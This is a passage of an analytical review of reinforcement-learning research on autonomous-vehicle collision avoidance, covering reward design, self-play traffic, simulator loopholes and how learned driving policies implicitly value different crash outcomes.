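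The learning car trains on a track with 15 other cars, which drive laps using a racing policy that the group had trained earlier. In one version, the learning car drives in the same direction as the others but faster, so it has to overtake them. In the other, it drives against the traffic. Training lasted 100 million steps in each version. The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 5 million steps and kept the best, which came after 40 million steps in the first version and 60 million in the second.

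At each step, the network receives an observation, here 170 distance measurements spread over a 90-degree arc in front of the car. The observation includes no map or labels, so a pedestrian and a post differ only in shape. The network then outputs an action, which consists of a throttle setting and a steering angle but no braking. It can therefore avoid a collision only by steering and easing off the throttle. A companion study, *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues, 2026), explains that braking was left out to match the scaled cars used in this research.

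The reward at each step is 5T², where T is the throttle from 0 to 1, minus 2 points if the steering swings from full lock on one side to full lock on the other. A collision has no separate penalty, but it ends the run and so prevents any further reward.

The computer then improves the policy in rounds. In each round, it runs the current policy for 2,048 steps, with some randomness so that it tries different actions. A second network estimates the expected return from each situation. If the car swerved left and the return was higher than this estimate, the swerve has a positive advantage, written Â, and training makes it more likely in similar situations. A lower return gives a negative advantage, and training makes the swerve less likely.

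One lucky swerve could change the policy too much. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used here and in several of the studies below, guards against this by maximising

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right]$$

where 𝔼 is an average over the batch and ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.15 and the old policy swerved left with a probability of 0.20. If the swerve had a positive advantage, raising its probability to 0.23 improves L, but raising it further gains nothing. After several passes over the batch, the computer discards it and collects a new one with the updated policy.

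The researchers moved the policy to the model car without further training. They replaced the simulated distances with readings from a laser scanner and sent the network's commands to real motors. In the tests, a second car approached the junction from the right, from the left or head-on. The researchers compared the policy with a model predictive controller that treats obstacles as if they repelled the car. They tested each method 10 times in each direction at 1 metre per second.

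| Direction of the other car | Predictive controller | Policy trained with the traffic | Policy trained against the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 7 of 10 avoided | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Head-on | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| From the left | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten trials per direction are too few to give strong evidence that one method is better. For each side-collision direction, the controller and the policies differ by one trial. The head-on gap is wider, at 6 successes against 1, but if the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5.7% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). Across all three directions, the totals are 21 successes out of 30 against 14, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. The evidence that training against the traffic is better than training with it is weaker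 still, since a split of 6 against 3 has a p-value of about 0.37.

The difference in computing time is much clearer. The policy took 0.206 milliseconds per command, while the controller took 13.2 milliseconds and needed about 12 rounds of optimisation. The policy's network has 170 inputs, two layers of 64 units and two outputs, which makes 170 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 15,104 weights. Running it takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 30,000 operations, compared with 960,000 for the controller.

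Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the controller's poor head-on result to its slowness, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason. If both cars drive at 1 metre per second, the gap between them closes by less than 3 centimetres in 13.2 milliseconds. The controller's simplified model of the car, or its planning only ten steps ahead, may matter more.

The test probably didn't push the tyres very hard either. With the wheelbase (0.3 metres) and steering limit (0.36 radians) from the companion study, the model car's tightest turn has a radius of about 0.8 metres. At 1 metre per second, that turn requires a sideways acceleration of about 1.3 metres per second squared, and rubber tyres on a dry floor can usually manage several times that. So the trials show that a policy trained on a racetrack can dodge a car at a junction it has never encountered, but not how well it would do near the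 limit of grip.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a learned avoidance policy on a real vehicle that had to avoid obstacles on a low-grip road. During training, the policy was penalised for entering states from which the car might not be able to stay safe. They report that it reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the methods they compared it with.

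### Three vehicles braking in a line

In some emergencies, the car only has to decide how hard to brake. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) simulates three vehicles driving in a line. The first brakes as hard as it can, the last does the same after a delay, and a learned policy controls the one in the middle. If the middle vehicle brakes fully, it may stop in time but be hit from behind. If it brakes more gently, it may hit the vehicle ahead. The vehicles exchange their speeds, positions and braking capacities by radio.

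When vehicle i + 1 runs into the back of vehicle i at a relative speed of ṽ, the harm to each is

$$H_i = \frac{m_{i+1}}{m_i+m_{i+1}}\,\tilde{v}^2, \qquad H_{i+1} = \frac{m_i}{m_i+m_{i+1}}\,\tilde{v}^2$$

where m is mass. The lighter vehicle suffers more. The two fractions always add up to one, so the total harm from an impact is simply ṽ², whatever the masses.

Suppose all three vehicles have the same mass. The middle one can stop clear of the vehicle ahead and be hit from behind at 6 metres per second, or it can brake less hard, hit the vehicle ahead at 3 metres per second and be hit from behind at the same speed. The single impact does 36 units of harm, 18 to each of the two vehicles involved. The two gentler impacts do 9 units each, or 18 in total, so the second option is less harmful on this measure.

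The reward includes a penalty proportional to the squared impact speed, so training favours slower impacts when collisions occur. The reward also penalises short gaps, short times to collision and jerky braking, and gives a bonus for runs without a collision.

Wang and colleagues compared the learned policies with an earlier analytical method, which calculates the constant braking force that does the least harm. A learned policy can do better because it can vary its braking from moment to moment. In one scenario, the PPO policy accelerated briefly before braking fully, which kept more room behind it. A policy trained on the same reward with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm slowed down for most of the run and kept more room ahead.

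The main test used 10,000 random scenarios with speeds of 18 to 22 metres per second and gaps of 5 to 10 metres. At those speeds, a vehicle covers the gap in about half a second or less, so many of the collisions were probably unavoidable.

| Strategy for the middle vehicle | Runs with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant braking | 85.2% | 9.9 |
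| SAC policy paired with constant braking | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| PPO policy paired with constant braking | 59.7% | 5.6 |

An average harm of 33.6 is equivalent to one impact at 5.8 metres per second in every run, and 5.6 is equivalent to one at 2.4 metres per second.

The researchers paired each learned policy with the analytical method because a neural network is hard to check and may do badly in some situations. In an emergency, the software predicts the harm from both strategies and uses the one with the lower predicted harm. They tested this in 5,000 scenarios with a PPO policy whose training had not yet converged. On its own, the policy crashed less often than constant braking did (74.7% of runs against 85.3%), but its average harm was higher (12.2 against 9.9). Combined with the analytical method, it crashed in 59.9% of runs, with an average harm of 7.4.

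A low collision rate is therefore not enough to show that a policy is good. The pairing is a safeguard that is easy to add, but it depends on accurate predictions. If the lorry behind has worn brakes but reports its normal braking capacity, both harm estimates will be wrong.

### Recovering from a skid

Imitation learning needs drivers who are good at the task, and for some emergencies there are hardly any. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (Lee and Kong, 2025) studies oversteer, in which the rear tyres lose grip and the car begins to spin. The simulated car gets a sudden sideways push at the rear on a slippery three-lane road and must then avoid up to two obstacles placed 30 to 70 metres ahead. The driver who provided the training examples succeeded in only about 15 of 100 attempts.

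A policy that copied this driver succeeded in 2 of 500 test runs. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded in 19%, because random actions almost never recover a spinning car, so the policy had few successes to learn from. The better of two existing methods that combine imitation with reinforcement learning reached 34.6%. Lee and Kong's method reached 81.8%. It copies the driver only where the driver's action has a higher estimated return than the policy's own action, and it adds the policy's best runs to the examples during training.

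Lee and Kong classed 87 of the 91 failures as physically unavoidable because obstacles blocked the direction the car was sliding. Excluding those runs, the success rate is 99%. That figure depends on their judgment that no other action would have worked.

Two conventional controllers were also tested on following 100 paths that the policy had driven successfully. One followed 71 of them and the other 47. This comparison favours the policy because it includes only runs in which the policy succeeded, and because the conventional controllers could steer but not use the pedals.

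When Lee and Kong raised the reward weight on keeping away from obstacles by half, the success rate fell to 65%. They suggest that the policy became too cautious to recover from the skid. A stronger safety term in the reward therefore doesn't necessarily make a car safer.

### Traffic made of copies

In each of these studies, the researchers decided in advance how the other vehicles would behave. In self-play, one policy drives many of the simulated vehicles at once, so nobody has to record or script the traffic, and it becomes more skilful as the policy improves.

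Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies this way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policies on a real car. Each run puts 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a 200-metre square with parked cars and pedestrians who walk fixed paths. The penalty for a collision varies at random from vehicle to vehicle, so the traffic includes some reckless drivers. The better of their two policies trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving in 8 to 10 days.

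The policy learned some good behaviour that the reward didn't specify. In 127 of 128 test scenarios that began in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes before turning. In 63 scenarios where two vehicles were on course to collide at a junction or roundabout, they never collided. But the vehicle on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of these scenarios. Hiding the line where the other vehicle should give way changed what happened in only one scenario. The policy had learned to avoid copies of itself without learning who has priority, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

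The policy's behaviour at pedestrian crossings was also inconsistent. It stopped for 39% of the pedestrians waiting to cross. When a pedestrian was already walking, it stopped before the crossing in 14% of scenarios, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. The simulated pedestrians never react to cars, so passing close behind one is safe in training, but a real pedestrian might hesitate or step back.

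In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) measured how much self-play policies depend on the traffic they trained in. They built 1,000 busy scenarios from Waymo recordings and varied the software that drove the other vehicles. A self-play policy almost never caused a collision when the other vehicles used the same kind of policy, but the collision rate was about ten times as high when they used a standard rule-based model, which follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The higher rate did not fall steadily over 100 billion training steps, so more self-play training of the same kind doesn't seem to solve this problem.

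Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce effective driving conventions that are incompatible with people. A small amount of human driving data may help. After the researchers added 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the training, the resulting policies could coordinate with recorded human drivers that were not in the training data. The recorded drivers can't react to the policies, so this is weaker evidence than a test among real drivers would be.

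Self-play isn't clearly better than simpler training. *DriveZero* (2026) compared it with training a single car among recorded and rule-based vehicles and found similar average scores, even though the self-play versions had twice as many training updates.

### Errors in the simulator

A policy trained by trial and error will learn any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that relies on mistakes in the simulation. In *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and Eskandarian (2024) trained a small wheeled robot that drove well in simulation but zigzagged in reality. The simulator had allowed the steering to jump from full left to full right in one step, which a real steering motor can't do. The later racing policies therefore lose 2 points for each such reversal. In the companion racing study, Sivashangaran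 and colleagues argue that zigzagging never made the car faster, since the penalty removed it without changing performance in simulation.

Lee and Kong had the same problem. An early version of their policy turned the steering wheel at 18,000 degrees per second, which took it from one end of its range to the other in a single 0.05-second step. They changed the action from a steering angle to a steering speed and capped it at 700 degrees per second. This fix is more thorough than the racing penalty, which applies only when the commands are at their exact limits. The cap also prevents a swing from 99% left to 99% right in one step, which the racing penalty doesn't cover.

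Simulated tyre physics can also be wrong. In Tartu, early policies took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road until Sisask and colleagues limited the friction available to each vehicle.

A reward can also have loopholes even when the physics is right. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a vehicle loses points for crossing it. The policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in a second simulator and attributed about 16% to this loophole. Most of the others happened because the second simulator counts a violation if the light changes before the car has fully entered the junction, even if the car has already crossed the line.

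Researchers found these faults by watching the policies drive or by moving them to another simulator or a real robot. The reward alone would not have revealed the faults, because it did not penalise them.

### Situations missing from training

A policy can only learn from situations that the simulator contains. The Tartu policies were trained on the map of one city. In the second simulator, they sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn even when there was room to complete it. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the training had not included turns like these.

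Training a policy where it will be used may not be the best preparation. In the 2024 robot study, a policy trained on a racetrack later explored 88% of a simulated area full of trees and boulders. A policy trained in that area with the same algorithm, for three times as many steps, explored only 8% because it kept driving in circles. The two policies had different rewards, so the racetrack may not explain the whole difference. But track boundaries force a car to turn constantly, while a car in an open area can go a long time without having to avoid anything.

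Trial and error also provides practice at recovering from mistakes, which recordings of good drivers rarely include. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), two versions of the same network start near the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the version trained by imitation drifts off the road.

Road conditions can differ from training too. Lee and Kong trained their policy at one level of friction. When they reduced the friction by 20%, its success rate fell from 81.8% to 37%. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because on a more slippery road even full counter-steering can't always stop the spin. The test doesn't show how much of the loss a policy trained on many surfaces could have recovered. With physical steering hardware in the loop and the original friction, the success rate was 78.2%, so the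 real steering mechanism lowered it much less than the reduced friction did.

One remedy is to vary the simulated physics during training. Sisask and colleagues gave each vehicle a random level of grip and random errors of up to 10% in its steering and acceleration, and left these values out of the policy's observations. Without the steering and acceleration errors, their policies made no meaningful progress in the second simulator, where the cars respond to commands in a more complicated way.

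What a car can't see is harder to reproduce in simulation. The Tartu policies trained with perfect information about nearby objects, including those that a wall or a parked vehicle would hide from real sensors. Such a policy would detect the girl in Santa Monica behind the SUV and could brake before she stepped out, so it wouldn't need to learn to slow down beside a line of stopped cars. Sisask and colleagues conclude that training has to include hidden objects and detection errors before the policies can work on a real road. The studies so far give good reason to think that a network can learn to swerve, brake and recover from a skid in simulation, but it does so reliably only under conditions close to those it trained in.

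## What a trained driver values when nobody says

Sivashangaran and colleagues gave their racing policy no collision penalty and no information about what is worse to hit, yet it avoided most of the collisions in their tests. The tests don't show what it would do if every path ended in contact. It would still hit one thing rather than another, and its training would have made that choice more likely. This is the main argument that every learned driver needs an explicit value function, meaning a written statement of how bad each crash outcome is, but it supports only a weaker conclusion.

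### Why some valuation is always present

Suppose a car can't avoid hitting either a van or a wall, and it steers into the wall. We can infer that its policy ranks hitting the wall above hitting the van in that situation, whether or not anyone intended a ranking. Economists similarly infer what people want from what they buy, and call the result a revealed preference.

Training depends on a ranking too, because the training signal, whether a reward or closeness to a human driver, has to score some outputs above others. Giving two crashes the same score is also a valuation, since it treats them as equally bad, so a driver is always trained on some valuation of crashes.

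This seems right, but "valuation" means very little here. A single choice ranks two outcomes in one situation, and the policy's other choices may be inconsistent with it. The same policy might hit a wall to avoid a van, a van to avoid a hedge, and a hedge to avoid a wall. No list of severities could reproduce those choices, because hitting the wall would have to be both better and worse than hitting the hedge. A network's choice might also be unrelated to harm, such as when it swerves left because of a tendency learned on a track with mostly left-hand bends.

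The valuation also doesn't necessarily have to be written down or consist of numbers, since a network can learn from recordings of human drivers, which contain no severity ratings. The engineers who build the car don't have to supply the valuation themselves, because they can take it from other people's judgments or from another trained model. Roff is right that someone must specify what "right" means before training starts, if that means choosing a training signal. The claim that someone must specify how bad it is to hit a pedestrian goes further.

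### A crash that only costs future reward

The racing policy shows how a price for crashes can arise without anyone setting one. The car earns 5T² points per step at throttle T, with a discount factor of 0.99, so a point counts 1% less for each step the car has to wait for it. A car that could drive at full throttle forever would therefore have an expected return of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.99^k \times 5 = \frac{5}{1-0.99} = 500$$

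A car that crashes loses the points it could still have earned, which are at most 500. Sivashangaran and colleagues call this loss an opportunity cost. They didn't add a separate penalty for crashing because it could make the car too cautious around other cars and the edges of the track.

The number of points the car would lose by crashing depends on how many it would otherwise have earned. At half throttle it would earn 1.25 points per step, so it would lose 125 points in a crash. At a fifth of full throttle it would lose 20. The car would thus lose 25 times as many points for hitting a person on a clear track as for hitting the same person when slower traffic had boxed the car in.

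The loss is the same whatever the car hits. The network couldn't take this into account anyway, because its distance readings don't identify what is ahead. A policy can act on a difference between two victims only if both its training signal and its sensors distinguish them.

If a collision is unavoidable, this reward still ranks the options, but badly. Suppose the car, at full throttle, can reach a wall in 10 steps or a person in 20. It would earn about 48 points before hitting the wall and about 91 before hitting the person. The policy with the highest return hits the person because she is further away.

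The reward also favours hitting her at high speed. Sivashangaran and colleagues note that T² rises with the fourth power of speed. At a steady speed, the time before impact is inversely proportional to speed, so the total reward collected before impact rises roughly with the cube of speed. When a crash is certain, this reward makes accelerating into whatever is furthest away the best policy, though nobody wrote a rule to do so.

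The tests never made the car choose between two collisions, so we don't know whether the trained network would behave this way. Unavoidable collisions may have been too rare in training for the network to learn much about them. The reward is reasonable for a simulated race, where there is nobody to hurt, but it becomes a problem when engineers move the policy to a road with people on it.

### How to find a reward's implied trade-offs

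Researchers have published many reward functions for self-driving cars. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. More than 80% relied on methods that learn from experience without building a model of how the traffic will respond. Most rewards add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and any such sum sets how much of one makes up for a loss in another.

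Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight sanity checks for rewards, including one that makes this rate visible. It compares three outcomes: the car arrives, the car stays parked, or the car drives part of the way and crashes. Let U be the total reward for each. If arriving scores highest and crashing lowest, there is some probability p of arriving at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked:

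$$U_{\text{parked}} = p\,U_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{crash}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{U_{\text{parked}}-U_{\text{crash}}}{U_{\text{arrive}}-U_{\text{crash}}}$$

This is the indifference point. If the car's chance of arriving is higher than p, the reward favours setting off.

Suppose a car earns one point for every ten metres and loses 1,000 for a crash, and the trip is four kilometres long. Arriving earns 400 points, staying parked earns none, and crashing halfway earns 200 − 1,000 = −800. Setting off therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked whenever the chance of arriving is above 800/1,200, or two thirds. This holds even if almost one trip in three ends in a crash, which is about one crash every ten kilometres.

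With a crash penalty of 100 instead of 1,000, crashing halfway earns +100, which is better than staying parked, so driving would be the better choice however high the crash rate. Knox and colleagues found this in seven of the nine rewards they checked, all from research published by 2021. None of the nine required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's.

A larger penalty would fix this only if it were enormous. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the reward above would need a penalty of about 100 million points, because the car would complete 250,000 trips worth 400 points each for every crash. Gerdes and Thornton's objections to huge penalties apply here too, because a tiny chance of a crash would outweigh everything else the car is supposed to do.

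A car can also learn to avoid collisions by hardly moving. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained several earlier methods in the same CARLA town. One gave a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, and its policy moved an average of 1.5 metres per test run. Another added terms for speed, lane position and smooth steering to a collision penalty. Its policy averaged 24 km/h but had one collision for every two runs, at an average collision speed of 16 km/h. Both rewards penalised collisions, and the difference in behaviour came largely from how much reward the car could get by driving.

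A reward also implies a trade-off for anything it leaves out. As Knox and colleagues point out, a reward that omits some attribute of an outcome gives that attribute no weight. If the reward has no term for impact speed, for example, a bump at 2 km/h and a crash at 60 km/h count as equally bad.

### Two recent rewards

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) gave a simulated car 25 points for arriving. They deducted 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, and 15 for leaving the road. Under these penalties alone, driving onto an empty verge is as bad as hitting a pedestrian and worse than hitting a car.

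The indifference points are no better. If a stopped car scores zero and never arrives, driving on scores higher on average as long as 25(1 − p) − 15p is positive, where p is now the chance of hitting a pedestrian. That holds until p reaches 62.5%, the point at which three arrivals offset hitting five pedestrians. If the alternative is certain to hit a vehicle, with a penalty of 10 points, driving on scores higher until p reaches 87.5%.

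These figures make the reward look worse than it is, because a car that stops can usually set off again. Suppose the pedestrian would be out of the way in two seconds, and assume that a point loses 1% of its value with every tenth of a second of delay. Waiting would reduce the value of arriving from 25 points to about 20.4, so driving on would have the higher expected reward only if the chance of hitting her were below about 11%. That is still an appalling risk to take to save two seconds. The full reward also has terms for speed, progress and smoothness, and a crash forfeits future points from these, so the true threshold would be different.

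Most of the ethics in this system is in a separate safety cost. Li and Okhrin build it from Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula and their terms for average risk, inequality and worst possible harm, with equal weights. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. It does this by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\bigl[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\,\bigr]$$

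where π is the policy, J its expected return, D its expected total cost and η the limit. The number λ sets how much reward the policy should give up to reduce the cost by one unit. Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The engineers choose the limit and the algorithm finds the exchange rate, so this is a numerical valuation that nobody wrote by hand.

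Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo recordings and tested it on 75 others. For comparison, they trained a policy on the reward alone, one with the safety cost subtracted from the reward, and a "selfish" one whose limit covered only the car's own risk. These are the averages with the strictest limit they tried:

| Training signal | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
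| Reward only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Reward minus a cost for everyone's risk | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Reward, with a limit on the car's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Reward, with a limit on everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Limiting everyone's risk cut the risk to others by 82% compared with training on the reward alone. In one scenario, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The policy trained only on the reward tried to overtake with very little room, while the one trained with the full limit stayed behind. The safety cost also breaks the tie between hitting the pedestrian and driving onto the empty verge, since driving onto the verge doesn't hurt any other road user.

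These numbers have several limitations. The risk figures in the table come from the same formula used to train the policies, and the figures for risk to others vary by about as much as their averages. The study also assumes that the car perceives everything around it correctly. The safety cost gives no extra weight to vulnerable road users, although Li and Okhrin say this would be easy to add.

The selfish policy's safety cost counted only danger to the car, yet the policy reduced the risk to others by 75% compared with training on the reward alone. This is probably because a car that avoids colliding with another vehicle protects the other driver as well as itself. Pedestrians would presumably benefit less, because hitting one hardly endangers the car, but the averages don't separate pedestrians from vehicles. A policy can therefore protect people even if its training gives their safety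 little weight, at least when protecting them also protects the car.

In a newer study, *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) used an even simpler reward. They trained a driving policy on recorded traffic, without a simulator, and also ran it on a full-scale truck on a snow-covered test track. The reward covers 3.2 seconds of driving at a time. If the vehicle hits anything in that time, whether a child or a bollard, or goes more than half a metre off the drivable area, it gets the same −5 and no future reward.

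A crash again reduces a vehicle's total reward mainly because the vehicle forfeits what it would have earned afterward. A vehicle making good progress earns up to about one point every tenth of a second, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it can expect at most about 100 points. A crash therefore reduces its total by up to about 105 points, only 5 of which are the penalty.

This reward would not help a truck choose between hitting a pedestrian and driving a metre onto the verge. The rest of the training might help, because it keeps the policy close to what human drivers did in the recordings, but such emergencies must be very rare in those recordings.

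The policy nevertheless did well with pedestrians, scoring 51.1 on a set of simulated scenarios with jaywalkers, while the best planner Selim and colleagues compared it with scored 43.6. If a car can avoid hitting anything, its policy doesn't have to value people above bollards. The lack of that distinction matters when the car can't avoid both, or when the policy has to set how much room to leave each.

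### Training with no penalty for hitting people

Huang and colleagues went further than the racing study, in which a crash ended the run. They removed every penalty for hitting vulnerable road users, so the car could hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, lose no points and carry on. It also lost no points for hitting another vehicle, but that ended the run.

The simulated town had 20 other vehicles, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. The policy received an overhead view of the traffic with every object correctly labelled, along with its own speed and the next 30 metres of its route. It could therefore tell people from cars, but the reward included no explicit penalty for hitting them.

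Vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images and text together, provided the signal instead. One of them, CLIP, scores how well a sentence describes an image. During training, the software uses CLIP to compare the overhead view with two fixed sentences: "The road is clear with no car accidents" and "Two cars have collided with each other on the road". The signal rises when the view fits the first sentence better and falls when it fits the second better.

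Meanwhile, an object detector checks the front camera for 11 kinds of road user and animal. If it finds one, a larger vision-language model looks at the last few camera frames and picks one of ten descriptions, such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then scores the camera image:

$$R_{\text{scene}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sim}(\text{image},\ \text{clear road}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sim}(\text{image},\ \text{chosen description})$$

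where sim is CLIP's measure of how well the text and the image match. The software adds the two scores and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, with −0.1 or less becoming 0 and 0.2 or more becoming 1. It multiplies this number by the car's top speed to get a target speed. The car earns the most when it drives at the target speed, stays in the middle of its lane, points the right way and doesn't weave.

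Suppose the top speed is 40 km/h and the total score on a clear road is 0.14. That converts to 0.8, so the target speed is 32 km/h. Then a pedestrian steps out and the score drops to −0.01, which converts to 0.3 and a target of 12 km/h. A car that stays at 32 km/h now gets only half the possible reward for speed, while one that slows to 12 km/h gets all of it. The policy can therefore learn to slow down near pedestrians even though there is no penalty for hitting one.

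Huang and colleagues compared this system with two others under the same conditions. One had a hand-written reward for smooth driving, and the other was their own earlier system, which used only fixed sentences about car accidents. They trained each system three times.

| Reward | Hits on vulnerable road users in training | Share of last 100 runs with such a hit | Share of runs with a vehicle collision |
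|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, for smooth driving | 556 ± 11 | 33% | 81% |
| Fixed sentences only | 608 ± 35 | 34% | 17% |
| Fixed sentences and scene descriptions | 476 ± 176 | 27% | 23% |

There were 14% fewer collisions with people when the system used scene descriptions than with the hand-written reward, and 22% fewer than with the fixed sentences alone. This is weak evidence that the descriptions protect people, because the new system's total varied so much between its three training runs that chance could easily explain both differences. The figures also don't account for distance. Near the end of training, drives with the hand-written reward were about 1.6 times as long as drives with the new system, so the hand-written reward may have led to fewer collisions per kilometre by then.

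There is better evidence that the new system slowed the car. When Huang and colleagues tested the trained policies on ten routes, the new system's collisions happened at an average of 0.7 km/h, compared with 3.9 km/h for the hand-written reward and 4.6 km/h for the fixed sentences. A car that has learned to slow near danger should collide at lower speeds, but these averages come from few collisions and don't show what the car hit.

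Even so, the new system still hit a vulnerable road user in more than a quarter of its last 100 training runs. Huang and colleagues don't report the same count for a version with the ordinary collision penalty restored, so we can't tell how many of these hits the penalty would have prevented.

### Where the values went

The test refutes the claim that every learning approach needs an explicit value function, although the protection was modest. Nobody specified how bad it is to hit a pedestrian, but the reward still favored slowing down for one. The values came from the pretrained models and from what the researchers chose to have those models detect.

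The results from the system with fixed sentences suggest that the wording may matter a lot. Its sentences were about car accidents, and it had the fewest collisions with vehicles and the most with people. Huang and colleagues attribute the collisions with people to those sentences. This isn't a clean test of the wording, because the hand-written reward in the comparison differs in many other ways, but the pattern would fit a policy that learned to protect whatever the sentences mentioned.

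CLIP learned to match images with text from more than two billion examples, but it was not trained to rank accidents by severity. Its scores measure how well a sentence describes a picture, which is a poor substitute for severity. Suppose a camera image of a pedestrian scores 0.20 for "clear road" and 0.30 for the chosen description, while an image of a cyclist scores 0.20 and 0.24. The scene score is −0.05 for the pedestrian and −0.02 for the cyclist. With a top speed of 40 km/h and everything else equal, the target speed is 4 km/h lower for the pedestrian. The car slows more for her only because the sentence fits her picture better. If she were half hidden behind a van, the sentence might fit less well and the car would slow less, although she would be in more danger.

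The researchers also had to decide how the car should weigh danger against progress. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy on the pretrained models' scores alone, without the terms for speed and lane position, it reached its destination in 40% of test runs, compared with 57% for the full system. It collided in one run in ten instead of one in five, but its collisions happened at an average of 9.5 km/h instead of 1.75 km/h. They trained this version only once, so chance may explain much of the difference, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the scores are enough on their own.

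A better vision-language model wouldn't necessarily give the driver better values. In the full system with its normal collision penalty, doubling the size of the larger model raised the share of successful trips only from 57% to 60%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model mostly chooses from a short list. None of the list's ten descriptions mentions a child or someone in a wheelchair, so a model that recognised either would have no way to pass this on.

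The list of 11 kinds of object that trigger a description is a rough valuation. It contains people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal, including elephants, zebras and giraffes. It leaves out cats, so a cat like KitKat would never trigger a description, even though the detector can recognise cats. The list therefore gives a giraffe in the road more weight than a cat, though it's unlikely that anyone decided it should.

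Because the list is written down, an engineer can spot this and fix it by adding one word. Li and Okhrin's equal penalties for hitting a pedestrian and leaving the road are just as easy to find and correct. Finding out how CLIP's scores weigh a cyclist's safety against a pedestrian's would take many experiments, and the engineer would then have no single number to change. So although a car can learn to drive without an explicit value function, writing one makes mistakes in its values easier to find and fix.

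## Learning the values from human drivers and raters

Engineers who don't want to specify severities themselves could get them from people. They can record how people drive, or ask people to rate possible paths or choose the better of two actions. Goodall's second phase depends on a method like these working. Such methods are also the most promising approach for anyone who thinks a car can learn what is worse to hit as well as how to swerve.

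### Copying drivers

ALVINN, the Carnegie Mellon project that Goodall mentions, was an early case of imitation learning. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained the first version on simulated road images. The later version, which he describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned from five minutes of a person driving a converted Chevy van at about 4 mph. It had 960 input pixels, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs for steering directions, with 4,950 connections in total. After training, it could drive at up to 20 mph, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

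A good driver rarely strays from the middle of the road, so Pomerleau's software shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 extra images, and adjusted the steering paired with each to bring the van back. This worked because the right steering for a van half a metre off centre can be calculated from geometry. No such calculation gives the right choice between hitting a cyclist and hitting a van, so engineers can't fill gaps in the crash record the same way.

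Those gaps are large. In the US figures for 2009 that Goodall cites, vehicles travelled about 160,000 miles for each crash they were involved in and 65 million for each fatal one. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult situations and kept about 0.03%, or roughly 2,000 miles. At the 2009 rates, human drivers covering 6.4 million miles would have about 40 crashes and a one-in-ten chance of a fatal one. Crashes in which the driver had time to choose what to hit must be rarer still.

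Even a large collection of crashes would be a poor source of values. A driver's actions in a crash depend on her values, but also on what she saw, how fast she reacted and how well she could steer. If she hits a cyclist while swerving round a van, she may have been protecting herself, or she may never have seen the cyclist. A network that copies her learns the same response either way. Self-preservation and panic, which Goodall wanted to keep out, enter the training data as correct answers.

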